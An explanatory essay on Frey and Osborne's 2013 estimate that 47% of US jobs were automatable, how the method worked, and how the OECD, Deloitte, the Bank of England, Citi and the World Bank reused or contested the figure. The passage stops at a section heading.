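# The influence of Michael Osborne's automation forecasts on policy and public debate

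## What Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013

The Frey–Osborne estimate is that 47% of employment in the United States was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, meaning computer-controlled equipment taking over the work. It comes from *The Future of Employment*, a working paper of September 2013 by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Frey was an economist at the Oxford Martin School, a research institute of the University of Oxford, and Osborne was a machine-learning researcher in the university's engineering department. The school now gives Osborne's first name as Maike, as in its *Robot-proof* (2019). *The Future of Employment* applies statistical methods from Osborne's field to a question and employment data from Frey's. The journal version, Frey and Osborne (2017), appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

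The 47% figure is based on a list of 702 occupations, each with an automation probability, a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the occupation is to be automatable. Frey and Osborne published the list, so anyone with employment figures could repeat the calculation. The consultancy Deloitte and the Bank of England did so for Britain, and the bank Citi, the World Bank and the White House used the scores in other ways. The conclusions they could fairly draw depend on how the scores were produced.

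### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Economists had mostly thought automation was limited to routine work, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane counted driving through city traffic as non-routine, but by 2010 Google had modified several cars to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that this limit no longer applied, and asked which engineering problems still prevented tasks from being automated. With the help of a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they settled on three, which they called bottlenecks.

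Perception and manipulation is the difficulty of recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places. Warehouses are easier for robots than homes, partly because their owners can rearrange them. Kiva Systems, for example, solved warehouse navigation by sticking bar codes to the floor. Creative intelligence is the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable. Programs could already produce novelty by 2013, and one had made thousands of drawings, but nobody could state human values clearly enough to encode them in a program. Social intelligence covers negotiation, persuasion and care, where a machine would have to read emotions as they arise and respond sensibly, using common sense that people find hard to put into words.

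To find out which occupations depend on these abilities, Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the skills and tasks each occupation requires. They merged its 903 entries into 702 occupations that matched the official employment statistics. These covered about 138 million jobs and left out roughly 3% of employment, mostly catch-all categories for which O\*NET had no data.

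Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge 70 occupations, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They read each occupation's O\*NET description and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform the job's tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if the answer was yes for all of its tasks and a 0 otherwise.

The remaining 632 occupations got their scores from a statistical model. Its inputs were nine O\*NET variables, each standing for part of a bottleneck:

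- for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job means working in cramped spaces;
- for creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Most of these are ratings of the level of ability a job demands. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is at the low end and open-heart surgery is at the high end.

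The model was a Gaussian process classifier. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f*, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the formula $P = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. The classifier learns *f* from the 70 labels by assuming that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. The relationship between ratings and scores need not be linear, so originality could matter only once persuasion passes some level. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, the probability moves towards 0.5 because the labels provide little information about it.

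Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. They measured its performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "automatable" occupation above a randomly chosen "non-automatable" one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Their classifier averaged 0.894, compared with 0.827 for a simpler linear model. This good result shows that the classifier reproduced the panel's opinions well, but the AUC could have been just as high if the panel had been consistently wrong about truck drivers, for example.

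Frey and Osborne treated the experts' labels as fallible and let the final model's predictions replace them. They like to cite waiters, whose job the experts had marked as non-automatable but the classifier rated as automatable. In a later article, *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) held that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved the classifier right. One chain shows only that some restaurants can manage without waiters, which does not establish that the occupation is automatable.

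Finally, Frey and Osborne grouped the occupations by their probability of automation, calling those above 0.7 high risk and those below 0.3 low risk, and added up the workers in each group. They estimated that 47% of employment, or about 65 million jobs, was at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk (the missing 1% is rounding). The 47% figure is a high-risk share, meaning the percentage of workers whose occupation has an automation probability above a chosen cut-off. It is also an occupation-based estimate, since everyone in an occupation gets the same risk.

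Most transport and logistics workers fell into the high-risk group, along with the bulk of office support staff and production workers. So did many service and sales workers, which Frey and Osborne found more surprising. They judged that jobs such as cashier and telemarketer need little social intelligence, even though these workers deal with people all day. Managers, teachers, most health workers, engineers, scientists and lawyers came out at low risk, though paralegals were at high risk. The probability of automation tended to fall as an occupation's pay and education level rose.

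### What the authors ruled out

Frey and Osborne judged whether machines could technically do a job's tasks, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. They wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out regulation, public resistance, future wages and the price of equipment, although a firm with cheap labour has little reason to buy a machine. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010 and only the substitution of machines for workers, so their figure excludes new kinds of work. Because a label of 1 meant a fully automatable occupation, the method could not account for machines that take over some of a worker's tasks and free the worker for others.

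Frey and Osborne gave no firm date for automation, describing the high-risk occupations as automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". Later studies that compare the scores with employment data, such as the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, therefore measure something that Frey and Osborne had declined to forecast.

Frey and Osborne were less cautious in some parts of the paper than in others. They wrote that the probability scale could serve as a rough timeline, and that occupations near the top were likely to be replaced relatively soon. They described a first wave of automation, then a plateau while engineers worked on the bottlenecks. They therefore overstated their own caution in 2018 when they insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and had nothing in it about pace. Frey has also contradicted that claim, telling the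 New Statesman that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". I think most readers of the full text would agree that Frey and Osborne predicted what machines would be able to do within roughly twenty years, but declined to predict what employers would do about it.

### One set of scores, three headlines

The 47% figure is one way to summarise a list of probabilities, and later users chose others. A made-up example of three occupations with 100 workers each, and automation probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, shows how much the choice matters.

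| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk share, cut-off 0.7 | 100 of 300 workers | 33% |
| Probability-weighted count | 90 + 60 + 10 = 160 workers | 53% |
| Median probability | the middle worker's score | 0.6 |

The probability-weighted count multiplies the number of workers in each occupation by the occupation's automation probability and adds up the products. A newspaper could correctly report from the same scores that a third of jobs are at high risk, that more than half of jobs are at risk, or that the typical job is more likely than not to be automatable. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would double the high-risk share to 67%.

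The 2013 method treats each occupation as either automatable or not, so the number of workers in automatable occupations must be 0, 100, 200 or 300. The weighted count of 160 is an average over these possible outcomes, and it concerns technical feasibility rather than actual job losses. For both reasons, it would be wrong to call it "160 jobs lost".

### The task-based estimates

The main rival method, the task-based estimate, uses the tasks that individual workers report doing, which can differ within one occupation. The best-known example is a 2016 paper that the OECD commissioned from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, three economists at the ZEW research centre in Mannheim. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* put the share of jobs at high risk at 9%, both for the United States and on average across 21 countries. The share was lowest in Korea and Estonia, at 6%, and highest in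 Germany and Austria, at 12%.

Their data came from PIAAC, an international survey that tests adults' skills and asks what they do at work. Because the survey's occupational codes were coarse, several Frey–Osborne probabilities usually fit each American respondent. The three economists assigned the respondent all of them, then used an iterative procedure to give the most weight to those that best matched the person's answers. They estimated how the probability varied with the respondent's tasks, and also with sex, education, skills, income and employer characteristics. They then used that relationship to predict a probability for each worker, first in the United States and then elsewhere.

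Arntz and colleagues took contact with other people as a sign that work would be hard to automate. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet in a separate American survey only 24% of these clerks did their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the probability was 92%, and only 4% worked without either. Frey and Osborne had already rejected Arntz and colleagues' inference for cashiers, who serve customers face to face but are still replaced by self-service tills. The survey figures show that clerks and salespeople deal with people, but not whether this protects them from automation.

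There is also a statistical reason for caution about the 9%. Predictions from an imperfect regression are normally closer to the average than the values it was fitted to. Some of the drop in very high and very low scores therefore probably comes from the fitting itself, not from the tasks workers do. A high-risk share is very sensitive to this. If the three made-up occupations had scores of 0.68, 0.6 and 0.32, the weighted count would still be 160 and the median still 0.6, but the high-risk share would fall from 33% to zero.

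Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, with a mean probability of 38% and a median of 35% across all jobs. The bands in the 2013 paper imply a mean of about 39% if every job is at the bottom of its band and about 71% if every job is at the top. The two studies' high-risk shares, 47% and 9%, differ fivefold, but their means differ less than twofold, so the studies disagree much less than the high-risk shares suggest.

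Two years later the OECD published a second task-based estimate, *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018), which covered 32 countries and stayed closer to the original design. Quintini's 2019 slides, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, describe the steps. Nedelkoska and Quintini used the Canadian part of PIAAC, which has much finer occupational codes, to find the occupations that the Oxford panel had labelled. They picked survey questions that resembled the original bottlenecks, fitted a model to the Canadian workers, and applied it to the other countries.

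They found 14% of jobs at high risk, again meaning a probability above 70%. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) put that at over 66 million jobs. Another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%, which the researchers took to mean significant change in how people do the job. The high-risk share ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Who is at risk of automation?* (2020), Temizel rebuilt the model, compared training data from different countries, and again found 14% overall, with 10% for the United States. The result therefore does not seem to be due to the choice of Canadian training data.

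This study also led to more than one headline. The 14% and the 32% add up to 46%, close to half, and a chart that Broecke presents on the OECD's website is titled "Automation is likely to affect 50% of jobs on average".

Quintini attributed about 70% of the gap in automation risk between Canada and other countries to different tasks within the same industries, and 30% to a different mix of industries. If that is right, multiplying American automation probabilities by another country's employment figures misses much of the difference between the two countries.

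### The reply, and what the dispute turns on

Osborne and Frey answered both studies in April 2018. They objected that the Mannheim economists should not have included personal characteristics in their model. They wrote that this approach makes a female taxi driver with a doctorate less likely to be replaced by a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The objection is sound in principle, because a driver's degree does not affect whether a self-driving car can do the job, though education and pay may partly stand in for tasks that the survey did not record. Sex is the weakest part of the example, since its coefficient in the Mannheim model is tiny (−0.034), while the one for high education is large (−0.497).

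Frey and Osborne acknowledged that the OECD's 2018 study avoided this mistake, but pointed out that its median job still had a 48% probability of being automatable. They objected to how the OECD researchers explained their lower figure. The researchers attributed it to differences between workers in the same occupation, but had not published the spread of risk within each occupation that would show this. Frey and Osborne doubted that truck drivers' work varies enough to lower the estimate from 47% to 14%. Even if it did, they argued, firms would simplify the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different jobs depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually bought tractors.

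The tractor is Osborne and Frey's best argument, and it shifts the discussion from what workers do now to what employers might reorganise. They argued that 47% is not an outlandish figure, because agriculture employed over 40% of the American workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. But that decline took most of a century, much longer than the decade or two given in the 2013 paper.

Frey and Osborne's last argument was that their non-linear classifier had a higher AUC than the OECD's linear model when predicting labels it had not seen. This is a reason to prefer their model for predicting the panel's judgements, but it doesn't show that the panel judged well. They also conceded that the 70 labels from Oxford are the only information about automatability in any of these studies, a point that press comparisons of the three numbers tend to miss. Because the 47%, 14% and 9% estimates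 all extend the same expert opinions to everybody else, agreement among them would not have shown that the experts were right. The estimates differ over how alike the workers in an occupation are, whether employers would make them more alike, and how many scores fall just above or just below 0.7.

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) later surveyed more than 150 specialists in machine learning and robotics and collected over 4,500 ratings of how automatable particular tasks were at the time. They used these ratings to estimate the automatability of more than 2,000 work activities. This was more detailed than the 2013 panel's assessment, which classified whole occupations as either automatable or not.

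## Deloitte and the Bank of England: the British figures

Deloitte and the Bank of England both used the Frey–Osborne scores to estimate how many British jobs were at risk of automation. In November 2014 Deloitte, a consultancy, put 35% of jobs, or about 10.8 million, at high risk. In November 2015 Andrew Haldane, the Bank's chief economist, gave a figure of up to 15 million, nearly half of all jobs. The figures differ because Deloitte counted only jobs at high risk, while the Bank weighted jobs by their probability of automation.

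### Deloitte's 35%

Frey and Osborne made the first British estimate themselves, for Deloitte's *Agiletown* (2014), part of a series on the London economy. In *Computers, robots and tripod martians* (2015), Angus Knowles-Cutler, Deloitte's senior partner in London, wrote that the team identified 369 job types and asked how computers and robots might affect each over the next ten to twenty years. The trade magazine Construction Management reported that Frey and Osborne had adapted their American research and kept its three bottlenecks.

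Applying American scores to Britain assumes that British workers do much the same tasks as their American counterparts, which Quintini's later comparison of countries makes doubtful. The British list of occupations is also about half as long as the American one, so some British categories had to cover several American occupations.

Deloitte also changed Frey and Osborne's cut-offs, which were 70% for high risk and 30% for low risk. According to its 2015 follow-up, *From Brawn to Brains*, high risk meant a score above 66% and low risk a score below 33%. Lowering the upper cut-off can only add workers to the high-risk group, so the British share would be 35% or less under the original definition. The gap between Britain and the American 47% is therefore, if anything, slightly wider than it looks.

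In London, 30% of jobs were at high risk and 51% at low risk, compared with 35% and 40% for the UK as a whole. Deloitte found that no other region had as large a share of low-risk jobs. Future of Work Hub (2014), a website about employment, described the low-risk group as "low or no risk".

Across the UK, jobs paying under £30,000 a year were nearly five times as likely to be at high risk of automation as jobs paying over £100,000. In London, they were about eight times as likely. Knowles-Cutler put 63% of London jobs paying £30,000 or less in the high-risk group. At one-eighth of that rate, roughly 8% of the best-paid jobs there would be at high risk.

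Deloitte nevertheless expected new jobs to outnumber the lost ones. Part of its evidence was a survey of 100 London employers, 73% of whom planned to increase their headcount over the next five years. Those plans are weak evidence about the following fifteen years, and the survey could not include employers that did not yet exist. In the same survey, 84% expected that their employees' skills would have to change within ten years.

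Deloitte used the estimate to argue that London should prepare sooner, with better education, workplaces, infrastructure and housing. Knowles-Cutler also called for competitive taxes and immigration rules that let firms recruit skilled foreigners. This was a natural reading for a firm whose clients are large employers, and it had little to do with mass unemployment.

Accounts described the risk in quite different terms. Deloitte's summary referred to jobs "at high risk from automation", while Knowles-Cutler and Future of Work Hub's *Advances in technology* (2014) used "at high risk of disappearing". Bentley's article in the newspaper City AM, *10.8m jobs set to be replaced by robots* (2014), converted the percentage into a number of jobs and presented their replacement as expected rather than as a risk.

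Deloitte published the qualifications in other reports. Its economists wrote in *Technology and people* that the Oxford analysis sheds light on the destructive side of technology, and that the creative side is much harder to predict. A year after *Agiletown*, Deloitte explained that its original predictions had assumed firms would overcome every barrier to developing and adopting the technology, an assumption readers were unlikely to infer from the 35% figure alone.

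### Checking the scores against fifteen years of jobs

In *From Brawn to Brains*, Deloitte used official labour force survey data to compare how employment changed in each occupation from 2001 to 2015 with that occupation's automation probability. It reported that technology had probably displaced over 800,000 jobs in lower-skilled, routine occupations and helped to create nearly 3.5 million in higher-skilled ones. On average, each new job paid about £10,000 a year more than the job it replaced.

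Some of the occupations that changed most:

| Occupation | Automation probability | Change in jobs, 2001–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants and other secretaries | 85% | −204,000 |
| Typists and related keyboard occupations | 99% | −108,000 |
| Bank and post office clerks | 98% | −83,000 |
| Shopkeepers and proprietors | 16% | −69,000 |
| Care workers and home carers | 50% | +271,000 |
| Teaching assistants | 56% | +235,000 |
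| Nurses | 1% | +186,000 |
| Primary and nursery teachers | 56% | +110,000 |

The scores predicted the largest job losses fairly well, as eight of the ten occupations that lost the most jobs had a probability of automation above 66%. They predicted growth less well. Care workers, teaching assistants, primary teachers and chefs all had scores in the middle band, and together they gained over 700,000 jobs.

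The 56% for primary teachers looks like a matching problem. Teaching assistants got the same score, while secondary teachers got 1%, and there is no obvious reason why a machine could teach six-year-olds more easily than sixteen-year-olds.

Deloitte concluded that the employment data supported Frey and Osborne's estimates. But nearly all of these changes in employment happened before the two published their estimates, and it was already obvious in 2013 that typists' jobs were disappearing. The comparison shows that the scores match an existing trend, but it can't show whether they predict future changes. This matters most for occupations such as drivers, where Frey and Osborne expected a break with the past.

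Deloitte's claim that automation had created about four times as many jobs as it had destroyed is weaker still, because it in effect credits technology with the growth in safer occupations. Britain hired more nurses and teaching assistants partly because of public spending and a growing, ageing population.

Deloitte also estimated the benefit to the economy at £140 billion in new wages. An extra £10,000 on each of 3.5 million jobs comes to only £35 billion, so most of the £140 billion is presumably the full pay of additional workers, many of whom would have found work anyway.

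Knowles-Cutler had similar figures for London, where 44% of secretarial and executive assistant jobs, 58% of filing clerk jobs and 56% of travel agent jobs had gone since 2001. Total employment in the city still rose from 3.6 million in 2006 to just under 4.3 million in 2014. These figures support the modest conclusion that particular occupations can shrink quickly while a city's total employment grows.

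### How the Bank reached 15 million

Haldane gave his figure to the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, on 12 November 2015. In *Labour's share* (Haldane, 2015), he explained that Bank staff had matched the Frey–Osborne probabilities to British occupations and sorted the jobs into three bands, with cut-offs at 33% and 66%. They found 35% of employment in the high band, 28% in the medium and 37% in the low. Their probability-weighted count was 15 million jobs in the UK and 80 million in the United States.

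That count draws on all three bands. Deloitte's figure of 10.8 million jobs, or 35% of the total, implies a workforce of about 30.9 million. Haldane did not give the average probability within each band, so the averages below are assumptions, chosen to show how to reach a total near 15 million.

| Band | Workers | Assumed average probability | Contribution to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, 35% | 10.8 million | 0.85 | 9.2 million |
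| Medium, 28% | 8.7 million | 0.50 | 4.3 million |
| Low, 37% | 11.4 million | 0.12 | 1.4 million |
| Total | 30.9 million | | 14.9 million |

The high-risk workers add less to the Bank's figure than to Deloitte's, because even they have some chance of being in an occupation that machines cannot take over. The other 20 million workers, whom Deloitte left out, more than make up the difference. The shares in the three bands are consistent with a weighted count anywhere from about 10 million to about 20 million, so the total depends heavily on where occupations lie within their bands.

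The matching also seems to have differed slightly. Deloitte and the Bank both put 35% of workers at high risk, but Deloitte put 40% at low risk and the Bank 37%. Different matching could explain this, and so could newer employment data. Moving 3% of workers from the low band to the medium band would add at most 0.6 million to the weighted count, so it can explain little of the 4.2 million gap.

The American column of Haldane's table is also flawed. It lists the shares from the 2013 paper under the Bank's own labels, although the cut-offs differ. It also gives 10% for the medium band, where Frey and Osborne had 19%, so the column adds up to 90%. These flaws do not affect the British result.

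Haldane's phrase "up to 15 million" is misleading because it presents a weighted count, which is an average, as a maximum. The phrase is easier to defend if it means that employers may not automate everything they can, but Haldane did not explain it that way. He called the calculation a "broad brush estimate" of the jobs potentially automatable.

### What Haldane argued from it

Most of the speech is economic history, much of it reassuring. Machines displace workers, but they also make goods cheaper, raising real incomes and creating demand for new kinds of work. Haldane found that British productivity had grown by about 1.1% a year since 1750 and real wages by 0.9%, with no lasting fall in the share of people in work. But the gains took time to reach workers, and each wave of technology had cut mid-skilled jobs.

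He thought the next wave might be worse because machines were starting to replace mental as well as manual work. Lower-paid jobs had higher average probabilities of automation, so automation could act like a regressive tax on the unskilled. He then warned that all such projections "may be far too pessimistic", as earlier ones by the economists David Ricardo and John Maynard Keynes had been. He still argued that thinking about policy would be prudent as insurance.

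Haldane considered three long-term responses, which he called relax, retrain and redistribute. Relaxing would mean working shorter weeks, as Keynes had predicted in 1930. Haldane was sceptical, partly because he had grown up in Yorkshire in the early 1980s and seen what losing work did to people there.

Retraining would shift education towards abilities in which people keep an advantage over machines, such as negotiation, empathy and building relationships. On redistribution, he discussed moving income from rich to poor, but spent longer on who controls companies. If workers owned the robots, they would share in the profits from replacing labour.

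Haldane linked automation to interest rates through the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In Britain it had fallen from about 58% to 53% since 2009. The Bank's official forecast assumed that it would recover, with wages outpacing productivity for some years. Haldane asked what would happen if cheap machines had weakened workers' bargaining power and the share stayed flat instead. Wage growth three years out would then be about 3¼% instead of 4½%, and inflation would be around 1.6% after two years, below the 2% target. He cited this and weak demand abroad as reasons not to raise interest rates.

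Haldane's conclusion about interest rates does not depend on the 15 million figure. In that calculation he assumed a flat labour share, which he could have done without any occupational scores. The figure made the case vivid for his audience of trade unionists.

In its press notice *Labour's Share* (2015), the Bank of England wrote only of "many millions" of jobs, although it attributed them to "the Bank's own calculations". The published speech has the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the Bank. A Bank staff blog post, covered in Finextra's *Millions of jobs at risk in Fourth Industrial Revolution*, repeated Deloitte's estimate of one-third of jobs, including over 2 million in retail and 1¼ million in health and social care.

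### From Liverpool to the Daily Mail

The figure became much better known a year later, when the Bank's governor repeated it. In *The Spectre of Monetarism*, a lecture given in Liverpool on 5 December 2016, Carney (2016) said that up to 15 million current British jobs "could be automated over time". He credited Haldane and gave the reference in an endnote, but did not mention the method or Haldane's caveat.

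Mark Carney's lecture was about why people in rich countries were losing faith in open markets, and most of it defended the Bank's low interest rates. He used the 15 million figure in one sentence, to support his argument that economists had said too little about who loses from trade and technology, and that governments should redistribute some of the gains and keep retraining workers.

The next day's Daily Mail headline was "Bank Chief: Robots to steal 15M of your jobs". The fact-checking charity Full Fact responded in *Robots and the future of your job* (2016), "That's one way of putting it." It confirmed that the Bank had made the estimate, but noted that Carney had given no time frame and that the American study had not tried to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. It added that new technology had so far created new kinds of work.

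Full Fact's check of the headline was fair, but it did not explain the number. It described the American study's high, medium and low risk bands without mentioning that the Bank had weighted every job by its probability of automation. A reader would naturally assume that 15 million British workers were in the high-risk band, when the Bank had put only about 11 million there. Tech Monitor was less accurate. It attributed "grim predictions" to the governor, Mark Carney, though he had only reported a colleague's calculation, which used scores produced by other researchers.

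### Carney's change of mind

A slide for Carney's talk in Toronto in April 2018, headed "huge range of estimates", lists Haldane's figure alongside the Frey–Osborne estimate and others from McKinsey, PwC, and Arntz and colleagues. Haldane's figure uses the Frey–Osborne scores, so two entries near the top of the range came from the same set of American probabilities and are not independent of each other.

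Carney (2018) again set the Frey–Osborne estimate beside the lower ones in the slides for *The Future of Work*, his Dublin lecture of 14 September. The slides do not name Haldane. The scale on the slide comparing the estimates is labelled "Jobs with tasks at risk by 2030", but Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations and set no such date.

In Dublin, Carney sided with the lower figures. Gulf Times quotes him as putting the share of jobs at high risk at "some 10% in the UK and 15% in Ireland", in line with the OECD's task-based estimates. Computing's *Impact of automation on jobs has been overstated* reports that he took this view because he expected automation to change many jobs without replacing them, and doubted that it would always pay. A human bartender, for instance, may be cheaper and more versatile than a machine, and better company. Computing converted the 10% into about 5 million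 jobs, but a tenth of British employment was a little over 3 million.

Carney also described much less economic damage than 15 million lost jobs would suggest. If the transition took 30 years and displaced workers found new jobs fairly quickly, total hours worked might fall by 2%, equivalent to a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment. He still expected a painful period of dislocation and rising inequality, and repeated a line from his Liverpool speech that every technological revolution "mercilessly destroys jobs and livelihoods" before new ones emerge.

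His main remedy hardly changed. Gazette reports him calling for mid-career retraining and suggesting that a universal fourth stage of education might eventually follow primary, secondary and tertiary. He had also called for continual retraining in 2016, when the estimated share of British jobs at risk was about half rather than a tenth, so his case for it evidently did not depend on the size of the estimate.

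### Parliament, the statistics office and newer scores

Within months, the House of Lords committee on digital skills cited Deloitte's 35% figure in its February 2015 report, *Make or Break*, as part of its case for teaching those skills more widely.

The Office for National Statistics estimated in March 2019 that 7.4% of jobs in England, about 1.5 million, were at high risk of automation in 2017, down from 8.1% in 2011. It used a task-based method and set the cut-off for high risk at a 70% probability of automation. Waiters and waitresses had the highest probability of any occupation, at about 73%. Because this was barely above the cut-off, the high-risk share was bound to be small, and a slightly lower cut-off would have raised it considerably.

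More recent official work on AI and jobs uses other measures. The UK government's *Impact of AI on UK Jobs and Training* broadly follows a method by Felten and colleagues that scores each occupation's exposure to AI. Exposure means that AI affects the work, whether by replacing the worker or by helping. The government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* bases its projections to 2035 on an existing forecast of employment by sector and occupation, adjusted using data on patents and job vacancies.

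*Agiletown* was about London, and in April 2026 the Greater London Authority (2026) measured how exposed the city's workers are to generative AI. It used scores from the UN's International Labour Organization, which it adapted to British occupations.

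## Citi, the World Bank and the White House

Deloitte and the Bank of England applied Frey and Osborne's work to British jobs. The American bank Citi used it to publish estimates for industries and cities, the World Bank for developing countries, and the White House for low-paid and high-paid occupations. The three institutions summarised the automation probabilities in different ways, and two sets of figures were described incorrectly when they reached the public.

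### Citi's partnership with Oxford

In January 2015 the Oxford Martin School set up a Programme on Technology and Employment with support from Citi. Frey and Osborne co-directed it. Frey was also the school's Citi Fellow, a title he still held in October 2023, according to his *Technology at Work v7.0* (2023). The partnership's reports appeared in Citi GPS, a series the bank publishes partly to "help our clients profit" from change. Citi's analysts wrote many of the passages on robots, software and particular industries.

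Citi got Oxford research on a subject its investors were asking about, and the researchers got a funded programme and a large business readership. The 47% estimate predates the programme by more than a year, so the funding cannot have influenced that figure, but it may have influenced which questions the researchers took up next.

The report *Technology at Work* (Frey and Osborne, February 2015) argued that digital technology was creating great wealth with few workers. Silicon Valley's three leading companies employed about 137,000 people in 2014 and were worth $1.09 trillion. In 1990, Detroit's three largest companies employed about 1.2 million and were worth $36 billion. This comparison counts only direct employees, so it leaves out workers such as those who assemble iPhones in Shenzhen. Firmer evidence is that industries new since 2000 employed only about 0.5% of American workers in 2010.

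The 47% estimate extended this argument into the future. Earlier computers had mostly replaced middle-income work, but Frey and Osborne expected machines to replace mainly low-paid, low-skilled work, which would widen inequality further. Oxford Martin School's *Job automation* (2015) summed up the conclusion that only a shift towards inclusive growth could prevent secular stagnation, a long period of weak economic growth.

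Frey and Osborne broke their estimate down by industry. They put 87% of workers in accommodation and food services at high risk, 62% in manufacturing and 10% in information. The figure for agriculture was only 12%, probably because machines had already taken over most of the farm work they could do. These figures cover 98 million workers, rather than the 138 million in the original estimate, because O\*NET linked an occupation to an industry only if at least 10% of the occupation's workers were in that industry.

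On other countries they were careful. They wrote that the 47% "cannot be directly transferred" abroad, although they thought the same occupations would be at risk everywhere. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, had applied the American scores to the European Union using just 22 broad job categories, and had put 54% of jobs at risk. Frey and Osborne thought this was probably too high. A broad category mixes occupations with very different scores, and the easily automated ones often employ relatively few people. National studies that used finer categories mostly found much lower shares:

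| Country | Bruegel, 22 categories | Studies with finer categories |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 51% | 36% (410 occupations) |
| United Kingdom | 47% | 35% (369 occupations) |
| Sweden | 47% | 53% (109 occupations), 37% (353 occupations) |

The two studies' estimates for Sweden differ by 16 percentage points, although both build on the same American scores. Differences between countries are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers sorted jobs the same way.

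### Cities, investors and tax credits

*Technology at Work v2.0* (Frey, Osborne and colleagues, January 2016) added estimates for American cities, which Frey and Osborne had made with the economist Thor Berger. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 38% in Boston to 54% in Fresno, California. Fresno's share was well above the next highest, 49% in Las Vegas. Houston, Sacramento and Dayton were on the list of cities "most at risk" even though their shares were slightly below the national figure of 47%.

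Detroit, Cleveland and Buffalo, which had lost many factory jobs to earlier waves of automation, were not on that list. Berger, Frey and Osborne concluded that automation would now threaten a different set of cities, including some that had specialised in services. They advised cities to become more innovative and attract skilled workers. That would lower a city's share of high-risk jobs, but partly by moving workers between cities. If engineers move from Fresno to Boston, Boston's share falls and Fresno's rises, but nobody's job becomes safer. A stronger argument for the advice is the economist Enrico Moretti's estimate that each new technology job supports about 4.9 other jobs in the same city. However, many of those would be in local services, where the 2013 risk scores are often high.

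Citi also surveyed its institutional clients in the third quarter of 2015. Of the respondents, 64% expected automation to pose significant challenges, for example to labour or the distribution of wealth, and another 21% expected it to do so to some degree. Yet 76% called themselves techno-optimists. About 70% thought that automation and 3D printing would encourage companies to move manufacturing closer to home, with North America gaining most and China losing most. The survey is evidence of what investors believed, but they had no special knowledge of which jobs machines could do.

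The clients ranked investment in education first among eleven policies. Robert Garlick of Citi, who wrote the report's summary, preferred tax credits for low earners to a higher minimum wage, which he thought could raise unemployment. He was wary of a basic income because of the taxes it might require. These views don't follow from the 47% estimate, which supporters of a basic income could have cited just as easily.

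### American scores in developing countries

The second Citi report also contained figures for other countries, taken from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*. The World Bank had estimated that two-thirds of all jobs in developing countries were susceptible to automation "from a pure technological standpoint". Its staff took employment data for 41 economies, mostly from household surveys, and gave each occupation the automation probability estimated for it in the United States. They then averaged these probabilities, weighting each by the number of people in the occupation.

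The result was 85% for Ethiopia, 77% for China, 72% for Thailand, 69% for India, 65% for both Argentina and Nigeria, and 55% for Uzbekistan. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 57%.

Like the British estimates, this method assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks abroad as in the United States. This is a particular problem for farming because O\*NET describes American farms, where machines already do much of the work. The estimate for a country with many smallholders depends on which American occupation the researchers matched them to.

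Frey explained the high figures in his chapter for Citi. Where labour is cheap, employers have little reason to buy machines, so people still do work that firms in richer countries automated long ago. Ethiopia's 85% therefore reflects both old technology that employers never adopted and new advances in machine learning. It measures how much work machines could do and is a poor guide to how much work they will do soon.

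The World Bank therefore published a lower set of estimates alongside the first. It adjusted the probabilities for the slower spread of technology in poorer countries, using research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on how long earlier inventions took to arrive. Steamships and motor ships, for example, took 131 years to reach Indonesia after Britain adopted them, while computers took 11 years to get from the United States to Vietnam.

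The adjustment is sensible in principle but hard to interpret. A delay affects only when a job might be automated, so a lower percentage makes sense only for a particular date. Frey and Osborne's scores have no firm date, and the World Bank did not add one in its note on the estimates. Comin and Mestieri found that although new technologies were reaching poor countries sooner, the gap in how widely people used them had grown. The World Bank adjusted only for the delay in arrival. Its lower figures could still be too high for countries where few firms use the latest machines, or too low if delays continue to shrink.

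The World Bank's text was much less alarming than the two-thirds figure suggests. It said that large-scale net job losses "should not be a concern for most developing countries in the short term". Even in the United States, the local labour markets with the most routine work had not lost jobs overall, and bank branches and bank employment had grown as cash machines spread. However, when Pakistan's central bank automated its systems, 3,000 of its 12,000 employees became redundant.

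The World Bank expected larger disruption in rich countries in the near future, because high wages make automation worthwhile sooner. This was roughly the reverse of the ranking by technical feasibility, in which Ethiopia came first. The Bank argued that poorer countries should use the extra time to adapt their education, social protection and labour rules.

### How the World Bank's figures became Citi's

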